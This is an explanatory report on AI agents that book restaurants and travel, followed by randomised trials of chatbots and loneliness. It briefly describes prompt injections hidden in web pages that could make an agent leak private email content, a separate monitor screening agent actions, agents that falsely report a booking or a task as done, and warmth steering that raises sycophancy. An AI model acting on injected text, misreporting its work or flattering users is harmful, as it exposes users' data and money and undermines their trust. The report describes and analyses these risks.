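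A language model can work with any request the user can put into words. Clemence (2026), in *Booking restaurants in the UK just got easier with AI in Search*, gives the example of a dog-friendly Italian restaurant in Shoreditch at seven on Saturday. But the model doesn't have to ask about missing details. If the user leaves out the time, the model may assume seven o'clock because people tend to eat then, and the user will notice only if they read the time in the final summary.

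Next the assistant plans which sites to search and in what order. Gemini Spark, Google's personal agent, shows its plan, and Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* advises users to check that the agent understood them. A plan can look sensible and still be too narrow. If the assistant searches only one reservation platform, it misses every restaurant that uses another, and a user who sees three decent options may not notice that any are missing.

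The assistant can find a free table by calling a booking service or operating a web page. When it calls a service, it sends a structured message with the date, time and number of people, and receives a list of free tables. This is quick and leaves little room for misreading, but the data may be old. When ChatGPT sold products directly in 2025 and early 2026, the availability, delivery times and costs it listed were often wrong or outdated, according to ForkLog.

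An assistant can also book by operating a website's pages, even if the site offers no service built for assistants. The model receives the page as text or as a picture and picks an action, such as clicking a date. Software carries out the action and sends the model the new page, and the cycle repeats. Travel Weekly's *Agentic AI Turns Searches to Sales* recounts how a reporter watched the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser book a flight this way in October 2025. On Southwest's website, the assistant selected the fare class, entered the reporter's details and chose the flight. It then paused for confirmation, as the reporter had asked, before paying with a card stored in the reporter's Southwest account.

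The assistant can make a mistake at any click, such as picking the 11th of the wrong month or leaving a travel insurance box ticked. Web pages can also contain prompt injections, instructions planted for the model to read and often hidden from human visitors. Google warns that these could lead Spark to post private information from a user's emails on a public website. A user who isn't watching the browser wouldn't notice any of this at the time.

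Before submitting the form, the assistant can compare it with its list of constraints. This catches a misplaced click but not a misread request, because if the assistant misunderstood which Friday the user meant, the form and the list will both have the wrong date. Only the user can catch that error, which is the main reason to ask for approval. An approval screen with the date, time and total lets anyone who reads it notice a wrong date, but it doesn't show the restaurants that the search missed.

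If the restaurant requires a deposit, the assistant pays it. If the page freezes and the assistant tries again, the user may pay twice and find out from the card statement. Finally, the assistant reports back to the user, and may mistakenly report a place on the waiting list as a reservation. The best protection is a confirmation sent directly by the seller, because it doesn't depend on the assistant's account of what it did. Southwest, for example, emailed the reporter moments after the purchase. However, a user who also lets the assistant tidy her inbox may never see such an email.

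### How much the assistant does alone

Some assistants find options and link to them, some prepare a transaction and wait for approval, and some complete it on their own. Google's AI Mode, a chatbot built into its search engine, began by linking. Farago (2025), in *New ways to plan travel with AI in Search*, announced that AI Mode would check several reservation platforms for available tables and send American users to a partner such as OpenTable to finish the booking. Google extended this to Britain in April 2026. The user makes the booking on the partner's page, where a wrong date would be visible.

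Most new products prepare the transaction. According to the trade publication PhocusWire, Google launched hotel booking inside AI Mode in the United States in August 2026, letting users pick a hotel and pay with Google Pay. Google has not added flights. In the same month, ChatGPT users became able to book a table through Yelp without leaving the chat, though they make any later changes through Yelp, according to PYMNTS's *Yelp Lets Users Book Tables From Within ChatGPT* (2026). Alexa+ also prepares transactions, through spoken conversation.

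Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in the United States in September 2026, keeps working after the user closes the app but asks for approval before it sends an email or buys something, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains that Sentinel, a program separate from the model, allows each action, blocks it or sends it to the user. This design is sound because a prompt injection that compromises Muse still has to get past Sentinel.

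Gemini's app automation comes closer to acting alone. Since March 2026, owners of some Pixel and Samsung phones in the United States and Korea have been able to ask Gemini to book a ride or reorder a meal. Gemini operates the Uber or DoorDash app until the task is complete, and the user can follow its progress and step in (Retail TouchPoints, *DoorDash, Uber Test Out True Agentic Ordering in Google Gemini*, 2026). Stepping in requires looking at the phone, so users will probably leave many of these orders unsupervised.

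One product can fall at different points on this scale for different actions. Spark normally asks before purchases, but Google cautions that a scheduled task may run while the user is offline and unable to stop a mistake. Before the launch, Android Authority published an onboarding screen with a warning that Spark might sometimes buy things without asking. Muse lets low-risk tasks proceed, and a free reservation could easily count as low-risk.

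A reservation carries risk for the restaurant, which loses an evening's income from the table if nobody comes. British restaurants were already reporting trouble with automated reservation requests when Meta's AI agent Muse reached the country in November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (2026) notes that the reservation platform Resy has told customers not to use automated agents on it.

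### OpenAI's retreat from in-chat checkout, and its return

OpenAI has tried several of these arrangements within 18 months. In July 2025 it released an agent that could navigate websites and asked the user to log in when necessary. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) presented it as a way to get tasks done "from start to finish". In September OpenAI added Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy products inside the chat. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT*, saw this as a step towards earning money from 700 million weekly users, many of whom paid nothing.

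Six months later, OpenAI returned checkout to the merchants. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) attributes the change to a lack of flexibility and says the company will focus on helping people find products. Low uptake was another reason. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* reports that Shopify's president said only around a dozen of the merchants on its platform were selling through AI tools, and that a person familiar with the project said users researched products in ChatGPT but did not buy them there.

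Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reports that Walmart shoppers who could buy inside ChatGPT did so at a third of the rate of those whom ChatGPT sent to Walmart's website. People who click through to a shop's website may already be keener to buy, so the comparison can't establish that people don't trust a chatbot with their money. Walmart replaced the feature with its own app inside ChatGPT, which supports linked accounts, loyalty benefits and Walmart's payment system, presumably because it thought shoppers had missed these.

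Evidence from China also suggests that people are willing to buy in a chat. Alibaba owns the chatbot Qwen, the travel platform Fliggy and the maps that Qwen uses, and connects them to the payment service Alipay, so it had far fewer outside partners to persuade. The Qwen app processed over 200 million shopping orders around the Spring Festival of 2026, and Fliggy itself reports that AI conversations now lead to bookings about as often as its ordinary booking pages do, according to PhocusWire.

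In November 2026 OpenAI returned to payments with ChatGPT Wallet, first for American subscribers to its Pro plan. Its earlier Instant Checkout required connecting merchants one at a time, whereas Wallet gives the agent a card number that works in existing checkouts. The remaining obstacle is that some sites block agents. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that United Airlines has announced it will block agents from booking tickets and that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform. Other sites block agents by accident because their owners have spent years tuning their defences to keep bots out.

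### Twelve steps at 98 percent

If a booking takes twelve steps and the assistant gets each one right 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all twelve are right is 0.98¹² ≈ 0.78. More than one booking in five would contain an error. For 98 percent of bookings to succeed, each step could fail only about once in 600 attempts.

The 78 percent estimate assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which they are not in practice. The true chance of a flawless booking is higher only if errors tend to occur together. If they always coincided, as when a site blocks the agent and every step fails, the chance would be 98 percent. If they never coincided, it would be 1 − 12 × 0.02 = 76 percent, so 78 percent is close to the worst case for 12 steps that each have a 2 percent chance of error.

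It also assumes that nobody corrects errors. An assistant that reloads the page and sees the wrong month can go back and click again. If it notices and repairs half of its errors, each step effectively succeeds 99 percent of the time. The table shows how many bookings out of 1,000 would contain an error under different assumptions about how often the assistant repairs its errors and how carefully the user checks the approval screen.

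| Errors the assistant repairs itself | Faulty bookings before approval | Still faulty if the user catches half | Still faulty if the user catches nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 215 | 108 | 22 |
| Half | 114 | 57 | 11 |
| Nine in ten | 24 | 12 | 2 |

Repairs by the assistant help more than they seem to, because they also save the user from having to reject a booking and start again. User approval can't catch every error, since some never appear on the screen. How carefully users check also depends on how often they find mistakes. A user who finds a mistake in one booking out of five will read carefully, while one who finds a mistake in one out of forty will probably start tapping "approve" without looking. Techlicious considers the reliance on frequent approvals a weakness of Muse, Gemini Spark and ChatGPT's agent mode.

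Benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, measure whether an agent completes a whole task instead of scoring each step. In τ-bench, which the AI company Sierra released in 2024, a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent has to look up orders and change bookings within the company's rules. The test then compares the company's database with the correct result, so an agent that falsely reports success still fails. GPT-4o, among the best models at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks. When the shop tasks were each repeated eight times, it succeeded on all eight attempts for less than a quarter of them. Models have improved so much since then that these scores are a poor guide to current assistants.

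Repeated tries are still useful because they can distinguish between agents with the same average score. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90 percent of attempts. If each attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed, the agent will succeed eight times in a row on a task only 0.9⁸ ≈ 43 percent of the time. If it always fails on the same tenth of tasks and always succeeds on the rest, it will succeed eight times in a row on 90 percent of tasks. Users could learn what the consistent agent is bad at, such as bookings for large groups, and make those bookings themselves. With the erratic agent, they would need to check even the tasks it had completed correctly before.

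### What a spending limit can do

Someone who lets an assistant make a purchase risks exposing their card number and buying the wrong thing. ChatGPT Wallet protects the card number well. The user adds a card once, then reviews the items, total and card before each purchase and approves it with their face or fingerprint. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the card network then issues a token, a substitute number with its own security code and expiry date, and charges the real card behind it. Neither the agent nor the shop receives the real number. Muse uses a one-time card from Stripe's payment service Link for the same purpose.

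The shop's fraud software may still reject the payment, because a purchase by an agent looks much like one by a fraudster's script. OpenAI therefore asks shops to recognise Web Bot Auth, with which a bot signs its requests so that the site can verify where they come from. A rejected payment is harmless if the assistant reports it at once, but it becomes a nuisance when the user finds out only on arriving at the restaurant.

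None of this prevents a wrong purchase. If the assistant enters the wrong date and the user approves it, the payment is still properly authorised. Wallet preserves the card's protection for eligible disputes, such as a defective item, and Link covers lost or damaged goods and some returns, but a table booked for the wrong evening isn't defective, lost or damaged. Wallet also records what the user allowed the agent to buy. This record would help the user if the agent bought something else, but would probably count against her if she had overlooked the date.

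Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually delegate purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. According to Android Authority, Google plans for Spark to pay through a new Agent Payments Protocol, with the user approving only high-stakes actions. A spending limit caps the loss from an error but doesn't make the error less likely. It needs to cover total spending over a period as well as each purchase, or an assistant with a 60-dollar limit per purchase could buy the same 50-dollar item ten times.

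By the earlier calculation of when a check is worth making, a user who values a minute at 50 cents could sensibly let an assistant that gets 2 percent of bookings wrong spend up to 25 dollars without asking. If the assistant got 21.5 percent wrong, as in the table's first row, the limit would fall to about 2.30 dollars. Few purchases cost that little, so a user should not let such an assistant buy anything without asking.

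### Who pays for the recommendation

An assistant can follow every instruction and still favour a seller that pays its developer. Suppose it ranks hotels by *u* + *λc*, where *u* is what a hotel is worth to the user after paying the bill, *c* is the commission the developer would earn, and *λ* is the weight the developer gives to its own income. The assistant will pick hotel B over a better hotel A whenever

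*u*_A − *u*_B < *λ*(*c*_B − *c*_A).

If hotel B pays 90 dollars in commission, hotel A pays 30, and *λ* is 1, the user can lose up to 60 dollars on a stay. He is unlikely to notice, because B also has a room available on the right date within his budget. A list of links at least lets him compare the two hotels, while an assistant that completes the booking on its own shows him only B.

Companies currently promise a low *λ*. A Google manager told PhocusWire that the company's hotel results in AI Mode contain no paid placements and that partners cannot pay to influence the ranking, but he did not rule out advertising later. Nine months earlier, Farago had told PhocusWire that Google would first build something people wanted and then "figure out what the kind of monetization path is". OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now. These promises cover the period in which users form their habits,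 and nothing obliges the companies to keep the promises afterwards.

A seller can also gain an advantage without buying a place in the ranking. Under a partnership with Expedia, Comet sends flight searches and bookings through Expedia unless the user specifies otherwise. Alexa+ looks for restaurant tables on TheFork. Booking.com has released its own agent, Lola, which books trips, concert tickets and restaurants (Dent, 2026, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*). Travellers who use Lola at least know whose agent it is, but a browser's default is easier to miss. Users can change the default with a one-sentence instruction, but only if they know it exists.

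Muse carries no advertising, and Meta promises not to share users' conversations with its ad systems. The Next Web points out that this is a policy Meta can revoke, not a technical restriction. Meta is working on an encrypted version that would protect users much better because Meta could not read their conversations. Users have reason to wait for that version, because in 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission fined the company five billion dollars for breaking an earlier privacy settlement, according to Techlicious.

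An assistant's knowledge of its user matters more when the user also confides in it. Someone who tells it about a death in the family and then asks for a hotel near the funeral has revealed that he will travel on that date at almost any price. Google doesn't share the rest of the conversation with its hotel partners, so the hotel can't raise its price because of the funeral. But Google, which ranks the hotels, has the whole conversation.

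## Experiments comparing a chatbot with a person or a diary

A lonely person who opens a companion app could instead message an acquaintance, write in a diary, watch videos or do nothing. How useful the chatbot looks depends on which of these alternatives researchers compare it with. Psychologists define loneliness as a gap between the company people have and the company they want, so someone with a busy social life can still be lonely. They often measure it with a version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which includes statements such as "I feel left out".

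### Fifteen minutes with Jessie

Investors in Replika told Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School that the app made its users less lonely, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) first looked for signs of this in app-store reviews. Reviewers mentioned loneliness in 19.5 percent of Replika's reviews but only 0.4 percent of ChatGPT's, and those who mentioned it gave higher ratings. But people who felt worse may have deleted the app without writing a review, so the team also ran experiments.

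In April 2023 the researchers recruited 601 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and assigned them to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-3 and was named Jessie, a name the team used again in its goodbye experiments. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale just before and after the 15 minutes.

| What participants did | People analysed | Before | After | Change |
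|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Talked to a chatbot they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Talked to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watched YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Did nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

Chatting with Jessie was clearly better than doing nothing, which made people lonelier. Its advantage over watching YouTube is less certain. Only the drop in loneliness after chatting was statistically significant, but that doesn't mean the two drops differ. Going by the reported test statistics, the difference between them is 3.7 points with a standard error of about 2.4, so it could easily be chance.

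The claim that a chatbot works as well as a person has similarly weak support. The two drops are almost equal, but the margin of error on their difference is about 6.6 points either way, nearly as large as the drops. The human partner was also just another paid participant, who typed to a stranger for 15 minutes.

The team excluded about half of the recruits, mostly for failing a confusing comprehension question, but including them didn't change the pattern. Only 37 percent of the people who talked to a chatbot posing as a human believed they were talking to a person, and the table leaves out the rest. Those who believed it had the largest drop, which may mean that believing in a human listener helps, or that more trusting people get more out of any conversation.

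### A week of sessions

A year later the team ran a week-long experiment with an improved Jessie, which used GPT-4 and kept notes on earlier conversations. The 314 people who completed the chatbot condition talked to it for 15 minutes a day, while 362 people in a control group only rated their loneliness once a day. The chatbot users' loneliness fell from 36.6 to 30.7 on average during a session. This drop is a fifth of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from being lonelier than 50 percent of the group to being lonelier than 42 percent.

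The relief doesn't seem to have lasted until the next day. After their sessions, the chatbot users were about 5.5 points less lonely than the control group, which puts the control group at roughly 36, almost exactly where the chatbot users started their sessions. Loneliness fell gradually over the week, but no faster with the chatbot than without it. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that participants may have experienced the daily questions as a kind of care.

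The *Journal of Consumer Research* published a revised version of the paper, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, in 2026. Its abstract, unlike its title, describes the reductions in loneliness over the week as "momentary".

### Feeling heard

To find out why talking to Jessie helped, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,381 people spend 15 minutes with one of three GPT-4 chatbots. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the caring companion and by 2.1 points with an assistant that would discuss anything but was told to stay formal and unemotional. It did not fall with a bot that could only convert units, do sums and correct grammar. Participants also rated how much they felt heard, using statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes". The companion scored 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited bot 12.

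The team then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate step. In their model, each extra point of feeling heard was associated with about 0.13 points more relief. The companion scored 45.8 points higher than the assistant on feeling heard, which corresponds to about 6.1 points of relief (45.8 × 0.133), nearly all of the 6.6-point difference between the two. How competent the chatbot seemed mattered much less.

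This is decent evidence, but the researchers randomised the chatbot's manner, not whether people felt heard. Someone who cheered up for another reason, such as enjoying the novelty, might then rate Jessie as a better listener. The assistant was also colder than most real products. It displayed "Processing your request, please wait" before each reply and labelled every message as AI-generated. Developers now train general-purpose chatbots to be warm, so they probably resemble Jessie more than the assistant in this experiment, and a lonely person may not need a companion app to get the same relief.

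Asking people about loneliness before a conversation might suggest the idea to them, so in a final experiment the team asked only afterwards. Loneliness among the 713 participants averaged 25.6 after talking to the companion and 36.9 after talking to the limited bot. The published version also reports that neither confiding nor distraction is enough to explain the benefit. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), an account of a seminar by De Freitas, adds that chatting reduced loneliness more than journaling did.

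### Two weeks with Sam or a classmate

Ruo-Ning Li, Dunigan Folk and colleagues at the University of British Columbia compared a chatbot with a person the participant might befriend. Their trial had 296 first-semester students, according to the paper's abstract, which is reprinted in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. For two weeks, some students texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, some chatted with a bot called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence a day about their day.

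In *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, Li told Hepburn that the team instructed the chatbot, Sam, to behave like a perfect roommate and gave it a memory, so that it could ask, for example, about a barbecue a student had mentioned days earlier. Li had expected Sam to do about as well as a random student.

Loneliness fell by about nine percent among students who texted a peer, compared with about two percent for both the chatbot Sam and the diary, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. However, students who chatted with Sam reported less negative mood than the diary writers. After the two weeks, the researchers left the chat rooms open for another week. A third of the pairs continued, compared with 14 percent of Sam's users and 3 percent of the diary writers.

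The researchers had a language model rate empathy in some 2,000 daily conversations, and Sam scored considerably higher than the human partners. The students, however, showed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. "You never have the chance to give something back" to a chatbot, she says in UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*.

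That may well be right, but the trial can't separate it from simpler explanations. A classmate can also complain about the same exam, or invite you to a study group where you meet other people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) also objects that the human pairs had met briefly face to face, and that it was unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. Li's description of Sam answers the objection about memory. The objection about the meeting is fair. Petrova (2026) confirms in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the pairs met in the laboratory before they began texting. Even a short meeting could make the later messages feel as if they came from a real acquaintance.

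### Why the results differ

The results seem to conflict mostly because the researchers measured loneliness at different times. Suppose a student's loneliness score is 37 before every chat, 31 just after, and 37 again by the next day. De Freitas and colleagues would record a six-point drop every day for two weeks, while the British Columbia team, who measured loneliness before the trial and again on day 15, would record no change. Li agrees that people feel better straight after talking to a chatbot, and Hepburn quotes her comparing it to a "digital painkiller".

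Chatting did better than journaling when De Freitas measured the effects immediately afterward. In the British Columbia study, chatting also did better than a one-sentence diary on negative mood, but neither had reduced loneliness much after two weeks.

The human partners also differed. A stranger on a paid-task website can offer fifteen minutes of typed conversation, which a chatbot can imitate fairly well, whereas a classmate might become a friend. First-semester students are surrounded by people looking for friends, while the online participants were around 40 on average and many had presumably settled into whatever social life they had.

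Even so, the claim that chatbots match people looks weaker than it did in 2024. In *Physiologically Stressful, Socially Connecting*, Proctor, Birmingham and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 297 people to a human conversation, a chatbot conversation or a control condition. The human conversation reduced loneliness more. Both kinds of conversation lowered heart rate variability, which the researchers read as a sign of effort. They think talking to a person takes some effort at first but is more rewarding.

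A longer trial with a commercial companion found no lasting benefit either. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 adults to use Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in the state of their relationships. A trial of that size would probably miss any effect smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations, so it can't rule out a modest benefit or harm. Month-long use may even make people lonelier. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, found that loneliness rose among French adults they had asked to talk to an AI daily.

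In the Replika trial, the Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game players after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and again after two, but the difference was gone by day 21. Perhaps the conversations reminded people of what they were missing. That would be useful if it led them to call a friend, though unpleasant for anyone with nobody to call.

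### People with nobody else to talk to

A housebound widow who is awake at three in the morning can't text a classmate. Her situation is closer to that of the participants who sat alone for 15 minutes and became lonelier. The people who talked to Jessie ended up almost 12 points better off than that group. It matters less to her that the relief is gone by the next day, because she can talk to the chatbot again then. Li's painkiller comparison supports this use, since many people with chronic pain take a painkiller every day without expecting it to cure them.

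De Freitas makes a similar argument in a newspaper essay, *Can AI make us less lonely?*, where he asks readers to "keep an open mind on any tool that helps at all". He also reports that the loneliest participants gained the most. But lonelier people's scores have more room to drop, and people who score unusually high on one measurement tend to score lower on the next even without help. To show that the chatbot helps the loneliest people most, researchers would have to compare them with equally lonely people who did something else.

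There is little direct evidence on isolated older people. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (2026) pools three randomised trials with 190 participants. On average, loneliness fell by 0.67 standard deviations more with the agents than without them, but results differed widely between the trials. The confidence interval runs from a benefit of 2.57 to a harm of 1.23, which is too wide to show whether the agents help or harm.

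Studies without random assignment look more encouraging. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older adults living alone, in which frequent users of a smart speaker had become less lonely after two months. They may have used it often because they were already feeling better. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, describes a New York pilot programme that reported a decline in loneliness among nearly 1,000 older adults who talked to a chatbot. But loneliness also declined among De Freitas's control participants, who only filled in a daily questionnaire, so a decline alone is weak evidence that the chatbot helped.

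Elizabeth Dunn, senior author on the British Columbia trial, thinks companions could be valuable for elderly and other isolated people. This seems plausible for people who would otherwise have no conversation, but many isolated people have no one to talk to only because nobody has arranged it. De Freitas and colleagues themselves cite a programme in which trained callers phoned people for about ten minutes, two to five times a week, and loneliness fell over four weeks. A town that can afford such callers should probably start with them and use chatbots when no caller is available, such as in the middle of the night.

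## Month-long trials that vary how the chatbot behaves

Companies that offer a chatbot decide whether it uses text or voice, how affectionate it is, and whether it discusses users' personal lives or only practical tasks. To learn how these choices affect people, researchers have to give every participant a chatbot, randomly vary how it behaves, and continue until the novelty wears off. Two large trials did this for four weeks. MIT and OpenAI ran one, and the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran the other.

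### Three ways of talking and three kinds of subject

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the MIT and OpenAI trial, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for about five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to type, to talk to a neutral voice or to talk to a more engaging one. They also assigned them to discuss personal matters, non-personal matters or whatever they liked. Each of the nine combinations had roughly 109 people. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

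The paper's two versions reach different conclusions. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, published when the first version came out in March 2025, reported that brief use of voice was associated with better well-being and prolonged daily use with worse outcomes. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, with less dependence. The October 2025 revision reports no significant effect of voice or conversation topic on any of the four outcomes.

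The first version's findings depended on how much people used the chatbot ("briefly", "moderate", "prolonged"), which participants decided for themselves. Once researchers split people by time spent, random assignment no longer makes the groups comparable. The revised result is the one to use, but the older one is still in circulation. In July 2026, *The User-In-Context Framework* cited the trial as showing that voice and type of conversation influence dependence.

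A trial of this size can miss small effects. With about 327 people in each of the three voice and text groups, it could reliably detect differences between two groups of roughly 0.2 standard deviations or more, or somewhat smaller differences after adjusting for starting scores. Because everyone used ChatGPT, the trial also can't show how participants would have fared without it.

### Why heavier users did worse

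Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they were given. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because people who were doing worse anyway may have chosen to use it more. Suppose half the participants would score 60 out of 100 for loneliness with or without a chatbot, and the other half would score 30. If the lonelier half talk to it for 15 minutes a day and the others for five, the heavy users will score 30 points higher for loneliness even though the chatbot has had no effect on anyone.

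Adjusting for loneliness on the first day only partly solves the problem, because it misses later changes, such as a relationship ending in the second week. The same objection applies to another result in the revision, that people who trusted the chatbot more and felt more drawn to it became more dependent, because the trial did not assign people their level of trust.

It would be better to assign the amount of use as well. A Stanford-led team came close by having regular ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for two weeks. Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, reports that they felt less lonely and interacted with more people in person. Most had used AI mainly for everyday work tasks, so emotional dependence is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps someone stuck on a spreadsheet asks a colleague when there is no chatbot to ask. Participants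 also knew they had given up AI, and may have made an effort to fill the time well. Even so, the experiment is better evidence that use itself can raise loneliness than any correlation from the MIT and OpenAI trial.

### Whom people would rather confide in

Two papers from 2026 address another question about the same 981 people. At the start and end of the month, participants said whether they would rather confide in a person or an AI about personal matters. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that the preference for AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, while the preference for humans fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent. The figures add up to more than 100 percent, so participants could evidently express both preferences.

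Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, split these changes by the subject that participants had to discuss.

| Assigned subject | Change in preference for AI | Change in preference for humans |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | +11.6 | −10.3 |
| Open-ended | +9.5 | −5.4 |
| Non-personal | negligible | negligible |

Shi and colleagues report these changes as percentages, but they are almost certainly percentage points, because the three groups' changes average out to roughly the overall change only if read that way.

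People who discussed non-personal subjects used the same ChatGPT for the same month and hardly changed, so the kind of conversation caused the shift in what people said they preferred. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that a good experience of confiding in an AI changes what people expect of it, and so whom they turn to next time. They compare it to a work friendship that starts with a shared task. ChatGPT was not instructed to give emotional support in this trial, and they conclude that regulation aimed only at companion apps will miss most conversations in which people confide in an AI.

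The paper's title overstates its evidence, though. A person who becomes more willing to tell a chatbot about her divorce isn't yet dependent on it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that stated preferences may not match behaviour. This is a serious concern because the assigned topic had no significant effect on how much participants socialised with real people. After a month, more than three quarters of participants still favoured humans.

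### Adding warmth inside the model

Researchers can easily assign a chatbot's voice and the subject of a conversation, but its manner is harder to assign. Developers usually set it with written instructions, which a participant can undo by typing "act more like a tool". In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tried such requests on models whose manner was set by instructions. The models' warmth changed by about four points on a ten-point scale, compared with less than a quarter of a point under the method the team chose instead.

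That method uses a steering vector. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers. A steering vector is another list of the same length. Software multiplies it by a number, λ, which sets the strength and direction of the change, and adds the result to the model's numbers at one layer. Real lists have thousands of entries, but suppose they had two. If the model's numbers are (0.2, 0.5) and the vector is (0.6, −0.1), setting λ to 1 gives (0.8, 0.4), and the later layers continue from there. Setting λ to −0.5 gives (−0.1, 0.55), which pushes the reply the other way.

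To find the right vector, Kirk and colleagues had three language models write thousands of examples in which one reply seeks a relationship with the user and another avoids it. A relationship-seeking reply might joke, claim feelings or experiences, disclose something about itself or show that it is invested in the user. For each pair, let *g*_warm be the logarithm of how many times likelier the vector makes the relationship-seeking reply, and *g*_cold the same for the other one. Training adjusts the vector to maximise the average of

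ln σ(*d* × 0.1 × (*g*_warm − *g*_cold)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*).

Here *d* is +1 when the software adds the vector and −1 when it subtracts it. Adding the finished vector therefore makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes distant ones more likely.

The team applied the vector to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, at strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. In a preliminary study with 297 people, participants noticed the increase in warmth from one strength to the next, and the replies stayed coherent. Raising the strength also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37 percent at a strength of −1.5 to 89 percent at +1.5. The trials used a narrower range, but the warmer chatbots probably still agreed with people more, as the retrained models of Ibrahim and colleagues did. So some of people's attachment to a "relationship-seeking" chatbot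 may come from enjoying being told they are right.

### Where ordinary models stand on the same scale

Kirk and colleagues also tested commercial products. They sent 100 test messages to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 rate every reply for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.69 to 1.20). The median 2025 model corresponded to about +0.27 on the strength scale described above.

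So an ordinary assistant from 2025 was already warmer than the unsteered Llama. However, a program scored the replies instead of human judges, and it scored only one reply per message. A single reply can't show whether a chatbot becomes more personal as a conversation goes on, as companion chatbots often do. The trend also ends in 2025, and developers have since replaced all of those models.

### Twenty short conversations

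For the main trial, 2,028 adults signed up to talk to the steered Llama every weekday for four weeks. They were representative of Britain by age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of the five steering strengths and a type of conversation, either emotional subjects, such as health and relationships, or debates about British policy. Half got a chatbot with notes on their earlier conversations, and half got one that started afresh each day. Another 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session with the chatbot and answered further questions about a month later.

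Each daily conversation lasted five to ten minutes, so twenty of them total 100 to 200 minutes. That is modest for what the paper's abstract calls "extensive AI use over a month", since someone who confides in a companion every evening can exceed it in a week.

The table gives the main differences in points on scales from 0 to 100. The first column compares the two warm strengths with the two cold ones, and the second compares emotional with political subjects. Round brackets mark differences that could easily be due to chance.

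| What participants reported | Warm minus cold | Emotional minus political |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot was likeable | +7.4 | +2.1 |
| It was engaging | +5.4 | (+0.6) |
| It was helpful | (+0.2) | −4.3 |
| It understood me | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| I am sad that this week's conversations are over | +6.0 | (+1.9) |
| I rely on it | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| I felt comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
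| I will seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.4 |
| It is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |

The topic of conversation affected reliance and future plans more than the chatbot's manner did. This fits the MIT and OpenAI trial, where personal conversations shifted people's preferences towards AI. The two teams used different models and asked different questions, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. Starting to confide in a general-purpose chatbot can be enough to lead a user to confide in it more, even if the chatbot has no particular charm.

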